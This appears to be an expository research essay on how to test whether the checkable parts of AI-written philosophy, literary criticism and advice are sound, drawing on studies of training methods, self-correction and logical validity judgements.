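# Are the checkable parts of AI-written philosophy, literary criticism and advice sound?

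## Hollow text, checkable parts and two explanations

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. People ask chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, for philosophical arguments, readings of literature and personal advice as readily as for computer code. A common complaint is that the philosophy, criticism and advice are hollow. The prose seems deep, with its technical vocabulary and considered tone, but on examination its content is empty, false or unsupported. Models do much better in mathematics and programming. Some observers conclude that the models do not understand the subjects they write about so fluently. Others think that the models have the ability, or could easily show it, and that training failed to correct them where answers are hard to grade. Philosophy, criticism and advice all contain components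 that can be marked right or wrong, and checking these can help decide between the two explanations.

### From bullshit to hollowness

The best-known account of a related idea is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (2005). Frankfurt says a liar must think he knows the truth, whereas "Producing bullshit requires no such conviction." Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, paraphrase his definition as something designed to impress and constructed without direct concern for the truth. This definition depends on the speaker's attitude, so it is hard to apply to language models, because philosophers disagree about whether models have attitudes at all. One group of researchers has tried to measure a model's indifference to truth with the Bullshit Index. Hollowness is a property of the text alone, so a reader can look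 for it without settling what, if anything, went on in the writer.

Pennycook and colleagues also disregarded the speaker. They took their statements from two websites that randomly arranged impressive words into grammatical sentences, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." One of the sites used words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, an alternative-medicine author. In their first study, 279 undergraduates rated the profundity of ten such statements from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The mean was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and 27% of the students gave an average rating above 3.

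The third study added statements for comparison. Its 114 American participants gave a mean rating of 2.72 to a pool of random statements and deliberately vague Chopra tweets, 3.05 to popular motivational quotations, and 1.44 to plain truths such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". The vague statements were thus rated about four fifths of the way from the plain truths to the motivational quotations. Participants who did well on a test of reasoning rated the vague statements lower but the motivational quotations hardly any lower, which the researchers interpreted as discernment rather than general scepticism. Their fourth study supports this interpretation less well, because the correlation between reasoning scores and the gap between the two sets of ratings was 0.10, down from 0.23, and too small to distinguish from chance.

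Popular accounts sometimes overstate the result. Thomson (2026), in *Deep-sounding but utterly hollow*, takes it to show that many people cannot tell genuine philosophy from pseudo-profound nonsense, but the genuine examples in these experiments were lines like "A wet person does not fear the rain". It is unknown how the same readers would do with a page of Kant.

A long answer from a language model is rarely hollow in the way these statements are. Its sentences mean something, and most of them keep to the subject. It tends to have other faults, such as a conclusion that does not follow, an interpretation of a play that relies on an event the play does not contain, or a claim so general that it would fit any topic. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Inspecting Intelligence, describes similar faults,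 including imprecise claims that only a careful expert would catch and vague wording that hides missing uncertainty. Rereading the sentence often does not expose such a fault, so the reader has to check the logic, the play or the facts.

Hollowness is distinct from factual error and formulaic style, though both can resemble it. A plain answer with a wrong date is mistaken, but it doesn't give a false impression of depth. Formulaic style proves little because, as the checkpoint essay concedes, a model can write a formulaic essay whose reasoning is sound.

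### What one can check

A part of an answer is checkable if a reader can mark it right or wrong using logic, the text under discussion or established fact. Suppose an essay argues that if determinism is true (if the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens), nobody acts freely, that determinism is false, and that people therefore act freely. The conclusion does not follow, because something other than determinism, such as pure chance in the brain, might also prevent people from acting freely. A logician can mark this step wrong without holding any view about free will.

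That argument is invalid. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are all true. This one would become valid if the second premise were changed to "determinism is true" and the conclusion to "nobody acts freely". Whether it would also be sound, meaning valid with premises that are all true, depends on whether determinism holds and whether people could still act freely if it does, which philosophers have argued about for centuries. So validity can be checked, but soundness can be checked only where the premises are matters of established fact. Validity is also easy to achieve, because anyone can make an argument valid by adding the premise that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion.

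In criticism the text itself supplies the standard. An essay on *Hamlet* might present "To be, or not to be" as the prince's remorse after he has killed Polonius. In the standard text Hamlet gives the speech in the first scene of the third act and kills Polonius three scenes later, so the claim is false of the play, however well the paragraph reads. (The check needs an edition: the First Quarto of 1603 places the speech earlier still.)

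Advice depends on facts that the person asking may have wrong. Suppose someone with influenza asks which antibiotic will clear it up fastest. Antibiotics act on bacteria, and influenza is a virus. The question contains a false presupposition, an untrue assumption it takes for granted, so even a considerate, well-organised comparison of antibiotics would be hollow.

A tester can ask a model about a checkable part directly or embed it in a larger request. For example, the tester can ask "Do antibiotics work against influenza?" or request a treatment recommendation for someone with influenza, without drawing attention to the point about antibiotics. A model could answer the direct question correctly and still recommend an antibiotic. Similarly, a bad inference is easier to spot in three numbered lines than in the middle of a fluent essay.

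The rest is the judgement part, which only expert judgement can assess. It includes the importance of an objection and the interest of a reading. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for years about AI and philosophy, pictures a philosophical problem as a tree of arguments, counterarguments and replies that grows exponentially. He says that choosing which branch to follow takes a great deal of intuition, and that philosophers who have read the same literature still draw different conclusions from it. A branch can be a waste of time to follow even if every step along it is valid.

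### How training scores an answer

Developers first train a neural network to predict text. They run it over trillions of words from websites, books and articles and adjust it to give a higher probability to whatever comes next in each passage. The result is a base model, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". Given the opening of a philosophy essay, a base model continues it with good or bad arguments, depending on what tends to follow such an opening. This training does not score sentences for truth. Developers then train the base model further, first on sample conversations and later by the methods below, to produce a post-trained model, the kind the public uses.

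In preference training, graders compare answers to the same request and say which is better, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the graders favour. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF); in related forms, another language model does the grading. An answer's score can reflect only what the grader notices. If the grader does not look up the scene in *Hamlet*, the misplaced speech does not lower the score, and the confident tone around it may even raise it. The participants in the profundity experiments rated single sentences, not chatbot answers, but a training score built on ratings like theirs would separate sense from nonsense only weakly.

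Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the grader's opinion with a computed check. The model attempts a mathematical problem with a known answer, or writes a program, and software compares the answer or runs the program's tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. This method is behind the recent gains in mathematics and code. According to the checkpoint essay, the check typically covers only the final answer, and a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that answers wrongly. The model can therefore earn a reward by guessing but not by saying "I don't know".

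Even with verifiable rewards, a checkable claim may not have been checked during training, because developers have to construct each check and decide that it is worth having. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or using Excel for financial models. A company could build one for the order of scenes in Shakespeare, but it is hard to know from outside whether any has, since developers do not publish their full training mix. Of the three examples above, the inference about free will is probably closest to what training did check, because mathematics and programming use much of the same logic.

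### Missing understanding or a missing signal

The missing-understanding explanation is that models write hollow text because they lack the competence the text appears to show. Millière and Buckner attribute the general form of this view to several critics, including Bender and colleagues (2021), Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), and Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025). These critics put the models' successes down to memorisation and shallow pattern matching. On a more careful version of the view, models can write new sentences, but they succeed on tasks close to their training examples and fail on tasks less like them. The main evidence for this version is brittleness, meaning that a superficial change in a task's wording can make performance collapse. On this view, the model that wrote the essay on free will would have learned the usual steps in such essays without understanding why each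 one justifies the next.

Millière and Buckner warn against reaching this conclusion quickly by inferring that a model trained to predict text can do nothing else. They call this inference the redescription fallacy. They also borrow from cognitive science the distinction between performance, how a system does on a task, and competence, the underlying ability. A model can succeed for the wrong reasons, for instance because the test questions were in its training data. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, so one hollow essay is little evidence of what the model that wrote it could have done.

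In a January 2026 comment, Dai raised the worry about philosophy in particular, writing that AI may not learn all the important parts of human philosophy in time, "even if it superficially looks philosophically competent". His reasons concern training. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), he compared philosophy with the human hands that image generators then drew badly, because good training examples of both were scarce. Developers can photograph more hands, and anyone can see when a hand has six fingers, whereas good new examples of philosophy are slow to produce, its principles are poorly understood, and it is hard to recognise how well one is doing. As the checkpoint essay summarises his position, AI skill is skewed towards short, easily verified tasks even more than human skill is.

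Dai thus attributes a real lack of competence to training, an account that doesn't fit neatly on either side of the usual division. The training-signal explanation further claims that models already have the competence or could easily acquire it, and that training rewarded answers for looking good where nobody checked the content. A commenter on Dai's post on hands described the mechanism in general terms, saying that preference training favors models whose output looks good to people but is bad.

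In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) separates the capability to do philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection from the disposition to do it, a distinction that Dai's argument blurs. He regards disposition as the main challenge, and suggests that part of the difficulty is that philosophy, and ethics above all, never receives empirical feedback. Forecasters, by contrast, can at least practise on questions whose outcomes are already known. Carlsmith is confident about capability because he thinks AIs that are better than humans at everything will be better at philosophy too, so his argument only indirectly supports a claim about present chatbots. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog does assess present models in *Can AI do philosophy?*, and places their philosophical answers above those of most undergraduates and somewhat below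 those of doctoral students. This is one reader's impression, but if it is roughly right, it would be hard to maintain that the models lack understanding across the board.

The checkpoint essay suggests that training with verifiable rewards may not only neglect philosophy but make models worse at it. It proposes that a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved partway through training, may do philosophy better than the finished model if it was saved before the heavy use of these rewards. Verifiable rewards might narrow the range of ideas a model produces, teach it to stop admitting uncertainty, and make its prose worse in ways that are hard to notice. The essay supports the claim about narrowing with experiments in mathematics and code, where models trained with verifiable rewards beat their base models on a single attempt but solved fewer problems than the base models when both were allowed many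 attempts. Other groups dispute this and report that longer, better-controlled training extends what a model can solve. The essay also notes that narrowing began before verifiable rewards, because preference training reduces variety too. As evidence about uncertainty, it cites OpenAI's o3, which made up answers to factual questions about people 33% of the time, compared with 16% for the earlier o1.

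None of this measures philosophy, and there are reasons to expect the opposite. Training with verifiable rewards seems to build the ability to hold a long argument together and check its steps. The lost variety may be suppressed rather than gone, because repeated sampling and suitable prompts recover some of it, though familiar habits of style tend to return. The essay's author knows of no evaluation that compares checkpoints on open-ended work, and suggests questions for one. One is why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent. He didn't prove that, and a grader can see whether a model points this out without having a theory of good philosophy. Another is which moral theory is correct, where the grader would have to judge how well the model handled a question that nobody has settled.

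## What each explanation predicts for the checkable parts

People who argue about the two explanations usually compare whole subjects. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which describes a way of training models to write better, for example, contrasts recent progress in mathematics and code with fluent but low-quality open-ended writing. This contrast fits the training-signal and missing-understanding explanations about equally well, because mathematics and philosophy differ in much more than whether anyone can check the answers.

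### Whole subjects and parts of answers

If a model does better at mathematics than at philosophy, any of several differences could be the reason. Philosophy may be harder. The training text also differs, because competition problems in mathematics often circulate with worked solutions, while a philosophy paper circulates with other papers that reject its conclusion. An essay also takes several pages and is judged more on style than a mathematical solution, which may take half a page and end in a number.

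Even in mathematics, developers' usual automatic check covers only the final answer. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues recruited 13 judges, all of whom had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, to grade more than 5,000 proofs written by models. On problems with a known final answer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its score when the proof had to be correct as well, and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. So o3 fairly often reached the right answer by an argument that did not support it. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, still sometimes does this. Results also varied by branch of mathematics in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), where models did worse at proofs in geometry and combinatorics than in algebra and number theory.

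Comparing checkpoints of one model, rather than subjects, would remove some of these differences. But according to the checkpoint essay, developers interleave different kinds of training, and even a checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning has probably learned to imitate the reasoning of models that had plenty of it.

Comparing parts of one answer keeps more factors constant. In an essay on free will, the inferences, the claims about what Kant wrote and the choice of objections share a topic, a prompt, a length and a style. If the inferences are sound but the objections are poorly chosen, the general difficulty of philosophy cannot explain the difference. The tester can also ask the model about one of those inferences alone, which keeps the content the same and changes only the setting.

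### Does the correction follow the skill or the task?

The training-signal explanation's prediction for the checkable parts depends on how far corrections learned in mathematics and programming spread to other writing. Rewards in those fields penalise many invalid steps. A model might learn from this to tell valid steps from invalid ones in everything it writes, which would improve the checkable parts of an essay on free will too. Or it might learn to be careful only in tasks that resemble those where a check came at the end, and an essay on free will does not.

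Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about how corrections spread in *Where and What to Reward?*. They point out that the usual comparisons between verifiable rewards and preference training change both the prompts and the reward, so they varied the two separately. They trained copies of a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects or ordinary chat requests. The reward was either a check of the final answer or the score of a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

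Before this training, the model solved 71.6% of a standard set of mathematical problems. Training on mathematics with checked answers raised this to 79.8%, and training on chat requests with the reward model raised it to 79.2%, although that reward model had no access to reference answers. Most of the gain came from fewer reasoning errors, which fell from 26.6% to about 20% in both cases. Rewarding the model for its chat responses therefore improved its mathematics too. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may respond partly to correctness.

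The transfer was weaker in the other direction. On a benchmark of open-ended requests, training on mathematics with a check gave a win rate of 29.9%, compared with 61.2% for training on chat requests with the reward model and 4.3% for the base model. The correction therefore seems to depend on the training task, but another language model judged the responses. The gap persisted on a second benchmark after an adjustment for length and formatting. Still, a win rate doesn't measure whether the inferences in the winning responses were valid, so these results don't rule out that the judge may have preferred answers that merely looked better.

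In philosophy, the evidence is mixed at best. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) found in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that models seldom judged philosophical critiques better when they reasoned at length first. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it does not generalise to conceptual questions. That explanation applies to the parts that need judgement as much as to the checkable ones.

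### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a tester tests a model on a checkable part, such as an inference, both alone and within an essay. To pass the essay version, the model has to write the essay without the faulty step, or detect the step if someone else put it there.

| Alone | Embedded in an essay | What would explain it | Where hollowness would lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Training corrected the skill, and the correction reaches essays | In the judgement parts, such as the importance of an objection |
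| Passes | Fails | Training corrected particular tasks, and essays were not among them | In the checkable parts too, wherever nobody checked |
| Fails | Fails | The model lacks the understanding, or no training ever called for the skill | Throughout |
| Fails | Passes | The model recalled a familiar answer, or the tester posed the separate question badly | Unclear until the tester has repaired the question |

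The fourth outcome can easily occur. A model may repeat a famous argument correctly because many textbooks contain it, then misjudge the same argument when it is about invented people. Or the step may depend on a premise from earlier in the essay that the tester forgot to include. In either case, the tester needs to check the test before drawing a conclusion about the model.

The second outcome is more ambiguous than the table suggests. If the model simply lacks understanding, it should fail both the separate question and the same reasoning in the essay. But a more careful version of that view allows the model to pass the separate question and still fail in the essay, because the separate question may be closer to its training examples. Two further tests help separate the views. The tester can reword the separate question and give it unfamiliar content. If the model then fails, it had probably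 matched a pattern. The tester can also ask the model to check every inference as it writes. If that removes the invalid steps from the essay, the model had the competence but was not using it.

### An invented example

Reporting results as a single percentage can mislead, as this example with invented numbers illustrates. A model's essays contain 100 inferences, of which a logician marks 24 invalid and 76 valid. A tester then shows the model each inference with only the premises it relies on and asks whether the conclusion follows. The model flags 20 of the 24 invalid inferences and wrongly flags 6 of the 76 valid ones. A second model, whose essays have the same counts, also wrongly flags 6 valid inferences but catches only 7 of the 24 invalid ones. For comparison, the last row shows a model that calls every inference valid.

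| Model | Invalid steps flagged | Valid steps wrongly flagged | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 of 24 (83%) | 6 of 76 (8%) | 90 |
| Second | 7 of 24 (29%) | 6 of 76 (8%) | 77 |
| Flags nothing | 0 of 24 (0%) | 0 of 76 (0%) | 76 |

The first model wrote 24 invalid steps and can recognise most of them when they stand alone, so its errors belong mainly to the second outcome in the earlier table. The second model's errors belong mainly to the third. Its overall score of 77 is only one point higher than it would get by accepting every step as valid. False alarms matter too, because a model that called every step invalid would catch all 24. With so few invalid steps, the detection rates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of about 64% to 93% for the first model and about 15% to 49% for the second.

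Judging each step is better than judging the essay as a whole. If each essay had ten inferences, each with an independent 0.76 probability of being valid, only about 6% of the essays would have no invalid step (0.76^10 ≈ 0.064). *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, proves the general rule that a chain of k independent items, each correct with probability at most p, is correct with probability at most p^k. The model tested there predicted 96% of the tokens (the words and symbols it works with) correctly on held-out examples, yet none of its proofs passed the checker. Mistakes in an essay are unlikely to be independent, because one misunderstood concept can spoil several steps, but a verdict on the whole essay still hides most of the information.

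Published results fall on both sides of the invented ones. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether 10,733 is prime. GPT-4 said no, explaining that it is 3 times 3,577. In a new session, it correctly said that 10,733 is not divisible by 3. Across three sets of questions, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT recognised 67%. But Zhang and colleagues asked the models to recheck only false claims, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%.

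*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) reported far lower figures. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected in mathematics and factual answers, then presented the same errors as if a user had written them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in how the two studies showed errors separately. Zhang and colleagues asked about one specific claim, such as whether a number is divisible by 3. Tsui put the faulty answer in the user's message and counted how often the model went on to reach the right one. The model therefore had to notice that something was wrong, so Tsui treats the figure as a lower bound. The errors also differed. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models had usually committed to yes or no with their first word, before any working, so a little arithmetic would expose many of their mistakes. To find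 out whether a model can assess an inference, a tester should ask about that inference directly.

Even then, recognising a bad step and writing a good one are different abilities. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes small models trained to judge whether a proposed route through a network visits every point once and returns to the start. On new networks, they told correct routes from incorrect ones with about 99% accuracy, but could not produce a single correct route. So the tester should also ask the model to construct a short argument. If it can recognise invalid arguments but cannot construct valid ones, it lacks an ability that its essays appear to show.

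### When the longer answer does the damage

Embedding a checkable part in a longer answer may lower its accuracy for reasons unrelated to what training rewarded. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) compared how models handle plain facts alone and embedded. They prepared five factual questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics, half of them popular and half obscure. They put the questions to 16 small open models, once one at a time and once with all five in a single request.

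Each model answered each question twice, once alone and once as part of a combined request. For most models, the two answers were both right or both wrong in 73% to 78% of cases, but every model was wrong both times more often than it was right both times. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues treat being wrong both times as a gap in knowledge. When the two answers differed, the model had usually been right when asked the question alone and wrong in the combined request, which they call a failure of retrieval.

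Accuracy in the combined answers fell steadily with position, from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. A purely training-based account does not predict this decline, because it is hard to see why training would have checked the first fact and not the fifth. Part of the decline may come from the questions, if the better-known facts tended to come first. A correct answer was also more likely after a run of correct answers and less likely after a run of wrong ones, which the paper describes as momentum. But a model that gets four facts right about a topic is probably reliable on that topic, so it would tend to get the fifth right even without momentum.

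The models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones. The method can still be used on larger models, with a control added. Besides asking about an inference alone and in an essay, the tester can embed it in an answer of the same length that training probably did check, such as the solution to a mathematical problem. A wrong step there tends to spoil the final answer, so training penalizes it indirectly. If the model does equally badly in both long answers, their length or complexity is the likely cause. If it does worse in the essay, that supports the idea that training corrects errors task by task.

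### When the skill may only be untrained

A model may fail in both settings for reasons other than a lack of understanding. Its training may never have called for the skill, or it may have misinterpreted the task. In everyday English a "valid point" is a reasonable one, so a model that calls an invalid argument valid may be using the word in that sense. The tester therefore has to check whether clearer instructions, a few examples or brief feedback fix the failure.

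Small changes to a prompt can reduce errors. When Zhang and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step", the models made no errors on one of the three sets of questions and far fewer on the other two. Cooper and colleagues report that a few examples led models to reason more thoroughly about philosophical critiques and avoid some, though not all, of their mistakes. Scores can also depend on the format of a test and how strictly it is marked. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the strongest models scored much higher once small repairs to their proofs were allowed, while the weaker models hardly gained. Strict marking can therefore make a nearly correct proof look like a failure of understanding.

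Tsui's main experiment is the most systematic attempt to test whether models are unable to correct their own errors or are able to but don't. Tsui inserted the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right result. The "blind spot" is the percentage by which the success rate falls when the error is in the model's answer instead of the user's message. It is 0% if the model corrects its own errors as often as the user's, and 100% if it never corrects its own. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. The word contains no information about the mistake, so the models must already have been able to correct it.

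Brief training also reduced the blind spot of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on school mathematics problems, from 0.971 to 0.347. After training on 5,306 examples of reasoning, the model reached the right answer in 55.6% of cases when the error was the user's and 36.3% when the error was its own, which gives a blind spot of 1 − 0.363/0.556, or 0.347. More than 98% of the training examples were not mathematical, so they can hardly have taught the model the mathematics it needed. They seem to have taught it to look back at its own work, and the habit carried over to mathematics, as it should if correction follows the skill.

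Tsui traces the blind spot to the sample conversations used in training, which consist of polished answers and almost never show a writer noticing a mistake. This is a small-scale version of the training-signal explanation, and it fits the finding that reasoning models, whose training includes many corrections, have little or no blind spot. The explanation is incomplete, though. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that earlier work had not formally explained why writing an error makes a model less able to detect it. The results also don't mean that models could catch most of the errors they make in practice. The inserted errors were often trivial, and the much lower figures for natural errors are consistent with real gaps in understanding.

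A repair also says less about whether the model already had the skill if the model needed a lot of help. A one-word prompt cannot teach logic, but several thousand marked inferences could, so a model that improves only after that much training could learn the skill but may not have had it before. The test should therefore use arguments on subjects that the feedback did not cover, and the tester should report how much feedback the model needed.

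### Easier parts, disputed grades and missing claims

The training-signal explanation predicts that a model's essays will have valid inferences and badly chosen objections, if correcting a skill on other tasks also improves it in essays. But the same pattern could arise because deciding whether a conclusion follows is easier than deciding which objection matters, in which case it would not be evidence about training.

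A tester can reduce this problem by including hard checkable parts, such as a long deduction with a subtle slip, and by giving the same parts to students to see which they find difficult. The tester can also compare checkable parts with one another. A model might do well on validity but poorly on the order of scenes in *Hamlet*, which training probably corrected far less. If students find the two about equally hard, training explains the difference better than difficulty does. This comparison still relies on a guess about what developers rewarded.

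The parts that call for judgement need expert graders, and experts disagree about them more than they do about the checkable parts. In Dekoninck and colleagues' study, two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. If judges err independently and each with probability p, they should agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which puts p at about 5%. Cooper and colleagues' raters usually found it easy to settle disputes about whether the claims in a philosophical critique were correct. They had more trouble agreeing on what a critique meant, or on how strong it was when it was neither excellent nor hopeless.

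Such disagreement lowers any model's measured agreement with the graders, so a model may score worse on the judgement parts than on the checkable parts even if it handles both equally well. One remedy is to score each expert against the others in the same way and compare the model's score with the experts' scores rather than with perfect agreement.

A vague text can avoid error by claiming very little. Imagine two essays of 1,000 words. One makes 12 checkable claims, of which 9 are correct, and the other makes 3, all correct. The second essay is more accurate, 100% to 75%, but the first contains three times as many true claims, and the second may be mostly padding. The tester should therefore report the number of checkable claims per thousand words along with the share that are correct.

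This matters especially when comparing short answers with long ones. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) hypothesizes that a short answer contains only the model's most certain facts, and that longer answers add less certain ones. A model could then do worse in essays simply because it makes more claims there. Asking for the same claims in both settings removes this difference. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues did this by requesting the same five facts each time.

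Vague text also makes it hard to identify the claims. Cooper and colleagues found that graders may read a good point into a loosely worded critique, and that models sometimes seem to make a correct point "by accident" and then write something that shows a lack of understanding. Their raters disagreed about how much credit such critiques deserved. A tester could instruct the model to state its premises and conclusions explicitly, which would make the claims easier to count. But more explicit instructions make the essay more like an exercise, and a model that passes may still write invalid arguments when simply asked for an essay.

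## Judging validity and reconstructing philosophical arguments

Training with verifiable rewards probably corrected models' logic more than any other skill that goes into a philosophical essay. If that correction carries over to arguments in words, models should be able to tell whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whatever the argument is about. They should also be able to reconstruct a philosopher's argument by supplying the conclusion that some premises support or the premises behind a conclusion.

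### The same argument for either party

*Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs’ Judgements* (Gubelmann and Karray, 2025) tests whether subject matter sways LLMs' judgements of validity, using arguments that favour one political party or the other. One argument concludes that Nikki Haley is a better politician than Kamala Harris. Its premises are that Haley is a Republican, that Harris is a Democrat, and that every Republican politician is better than every Democratic one. The argument is valid, even though the last premise is absurd. Swapping the names and parties gives an argument of the same form for the opposite conclusion. Replacing "better" with "taller" in the last premise makes both arguments invalid.

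Half of the arguments were looser "material" inferences, whose premises make the conclusion reasonable without guaranteeing it, so they are not strictly valid. In one, a speaker prefers Haley because the Republicans are more competent on the issues the speaker cares about most. The right-leaning and left-leaning versions also differ in more than names, since the first mentions immigration and the second abortion. The formal arguments are therefore the stricter test.

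Gubelmann and Karray also varied the order of the sentences, sometimes added an irrelevant one, and gave the models 0, 8 or 32 solved examples. This produced 3,216 test items in English and another 3,216 in German about Swiss politics. The 16 model configurations were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, most of which were tested at two levels of numerical precision.

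In English, the models were right 68% of the time without examples and 77% with 32, on a test where guessing gives 50%. In German, they reached only 67% even with 32 examples. GPT-4o did best, at about 98% in English with 32 examples, but in German it still judged 31% of the invalid arguments to be valid.

Gubelmann and Karray calculate the bias score only from a model's errors. For each side, they subtract the number of valid arguments the model rejected from the number of invalid ones it accepted. They then subtract the left's result from the right's and divide by the number of arguments per side. Suppose there are 1,000 arguments per side, and a model wrongly accepts 100 right-leaning arguments and wrongly rejects 30, but wrongly accepts 150 left-leaning arguments and wrongly rejects 45. The score is ((100 − 30) − (150 − 45))/1,000, or −3.5%. Because each side has the same number of valid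 arguments, the score equals the right's acceptance rate minus the left's, so this model accepts left-leaning arguments 3.5 percentage points more often.

The average bias score in English was −6% without examples, −3% with eight and −4% with 32. GPT-4o's bias was between −2% and 1% and not statistically significant. Bias was stronger in the formal inferences (−5%) than in the material ones (−3%), where people can reasonably disagree. Gubelmann and Karray had expected the opposite. In German the bias was small and changed direction as the number of examples grew.

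Most of the errors had nothing to do with politics. When Gubelmann and Karray replaced the politicians with chess and poker players, accuracy was slightly lower, between 66% and 73%. An irrelevant sentence caused far more errors than a party label. Adding "the sun rises every day" to a formally valid argument cannot make it invalid, but when given no solved examples, the models accepted only about a fifth of the valid arguments that contained it.

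Even a small effect of content matters, because validity depends on form alone. A model that accepts the argument for Harris and rejects its twin for Haley is using something besides the form, and that may also explain some of its correct verdicts. This would be hard to notice in an essay, because essays often argue for conclusions that their readers already find plausible, and a model that mistakes plausibility for validity would miss the faulty steps. But people also tend to accept bad arguments for believable conclusions and reject good arguments for unbelievable ones. Psychologists call this belief bias, and few would infer from it that people have no grasp of logic.

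### Belief bias in syllogisms

The models in that study date from 2024, and several newer ones judge simple arguments almost perfectly. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) gave 14 models 160 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion that mostly use "all", "no" or "some". One was "All things with an engine need oil; Cars need oil; Therefore, cars have engines." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because things without engines might need oil too. They wrote 40 syllogisms by hand and made three variants of each, one with nonsense words such as "blargs", one with the premises in reverse order, and one with both changes. The instructions defined "correct" to mean that the conclusion follows from the premises, which rules out the everyday sense of "valid", as in "a valid point".

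Four models scored 99% or more, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small open model GPT-OSS-20B. Poddar and colleagues measured belief bias by subtracting a model's accuracy on syllogisms where logic and belief conflict from its accuracy on those where they agree. The bias was below 2 points for these four models but reached 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

The larger figures exaggerate the influence of belief. Nonsense conclusions were counted as unbelievable, so the share of valid syllogisms differs between the group where logic and belief agree and the group where they conflict. The published totals imply that 64 of the 82 syllogisms in the first group are invalid, while 58 of the 78 in the second are valid. A model that answered "incorrect" every time would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, an apparent belief bias of 52 points even though belief had no effect on its answers.

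One can roughly correct for this by using each model's published precision and recall to calculate how often it accepted valid and invalid syllogisms overall. The table compares the reported bias with the bias those rates would produce if believability made no difference.

| Model | Accuracy | Reported bias (points) | Expected without any effect of belief | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | +1.4 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
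| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 96.0% | +7.5 | +1.5 | +6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.9% | +12.5 | +2.4 | +10.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 69.8% | +31.6 | +23.1 | +8.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B IT | 68.4% | −13.7 | −24.6 | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 59.2% | +46.9 | +42.9 | +4.0 |

Most of Llama 3.2 3B's apparent bias comes from rejecting nearly every argument. Gemma 3 seemed biased against believable conclusions only because it accepts most arguments. After the correction, it shows the usual bias toward believable conclusions. The remaining bias is 4 to 11 points for the five weaker models in the table and under 1 point for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

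Model size does not explain which models did well. GPT-OSS-20B scored 99.5%, while Llama 3.3, with more than three times as many parameters, scored 69.8%. Poddar and colleagues attribute such gaps to architecture and training, though they varied neither. The version of Qwen3-Next trained to reason at length scored 72.7%, below the ordinary version's 79.4%, which seems to count against training as the cause. The reasoning version accepted only 43% of the valid syllogisms, but 99% of those it accepted were valid. Poddar and colleagues required a one-word answer and counted ties between repeated answers as "incorrect". A scoring program that failed to read many of the model's answers could produce a similar pattern, but the paper reports no such fault.

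A model could also score highly on syllogisms by memorising which patterns are valid. Each of the three statements can take four forms, and the terms can be arranged in four ways, so there are only 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible patterns, of which traditional logic counts 24 as valid. A high score on syllogisms with nonsense words shows that the model doesn't depend on familiar content, but it could still have memorised the valid patterns, because changing the words doesn't change them.

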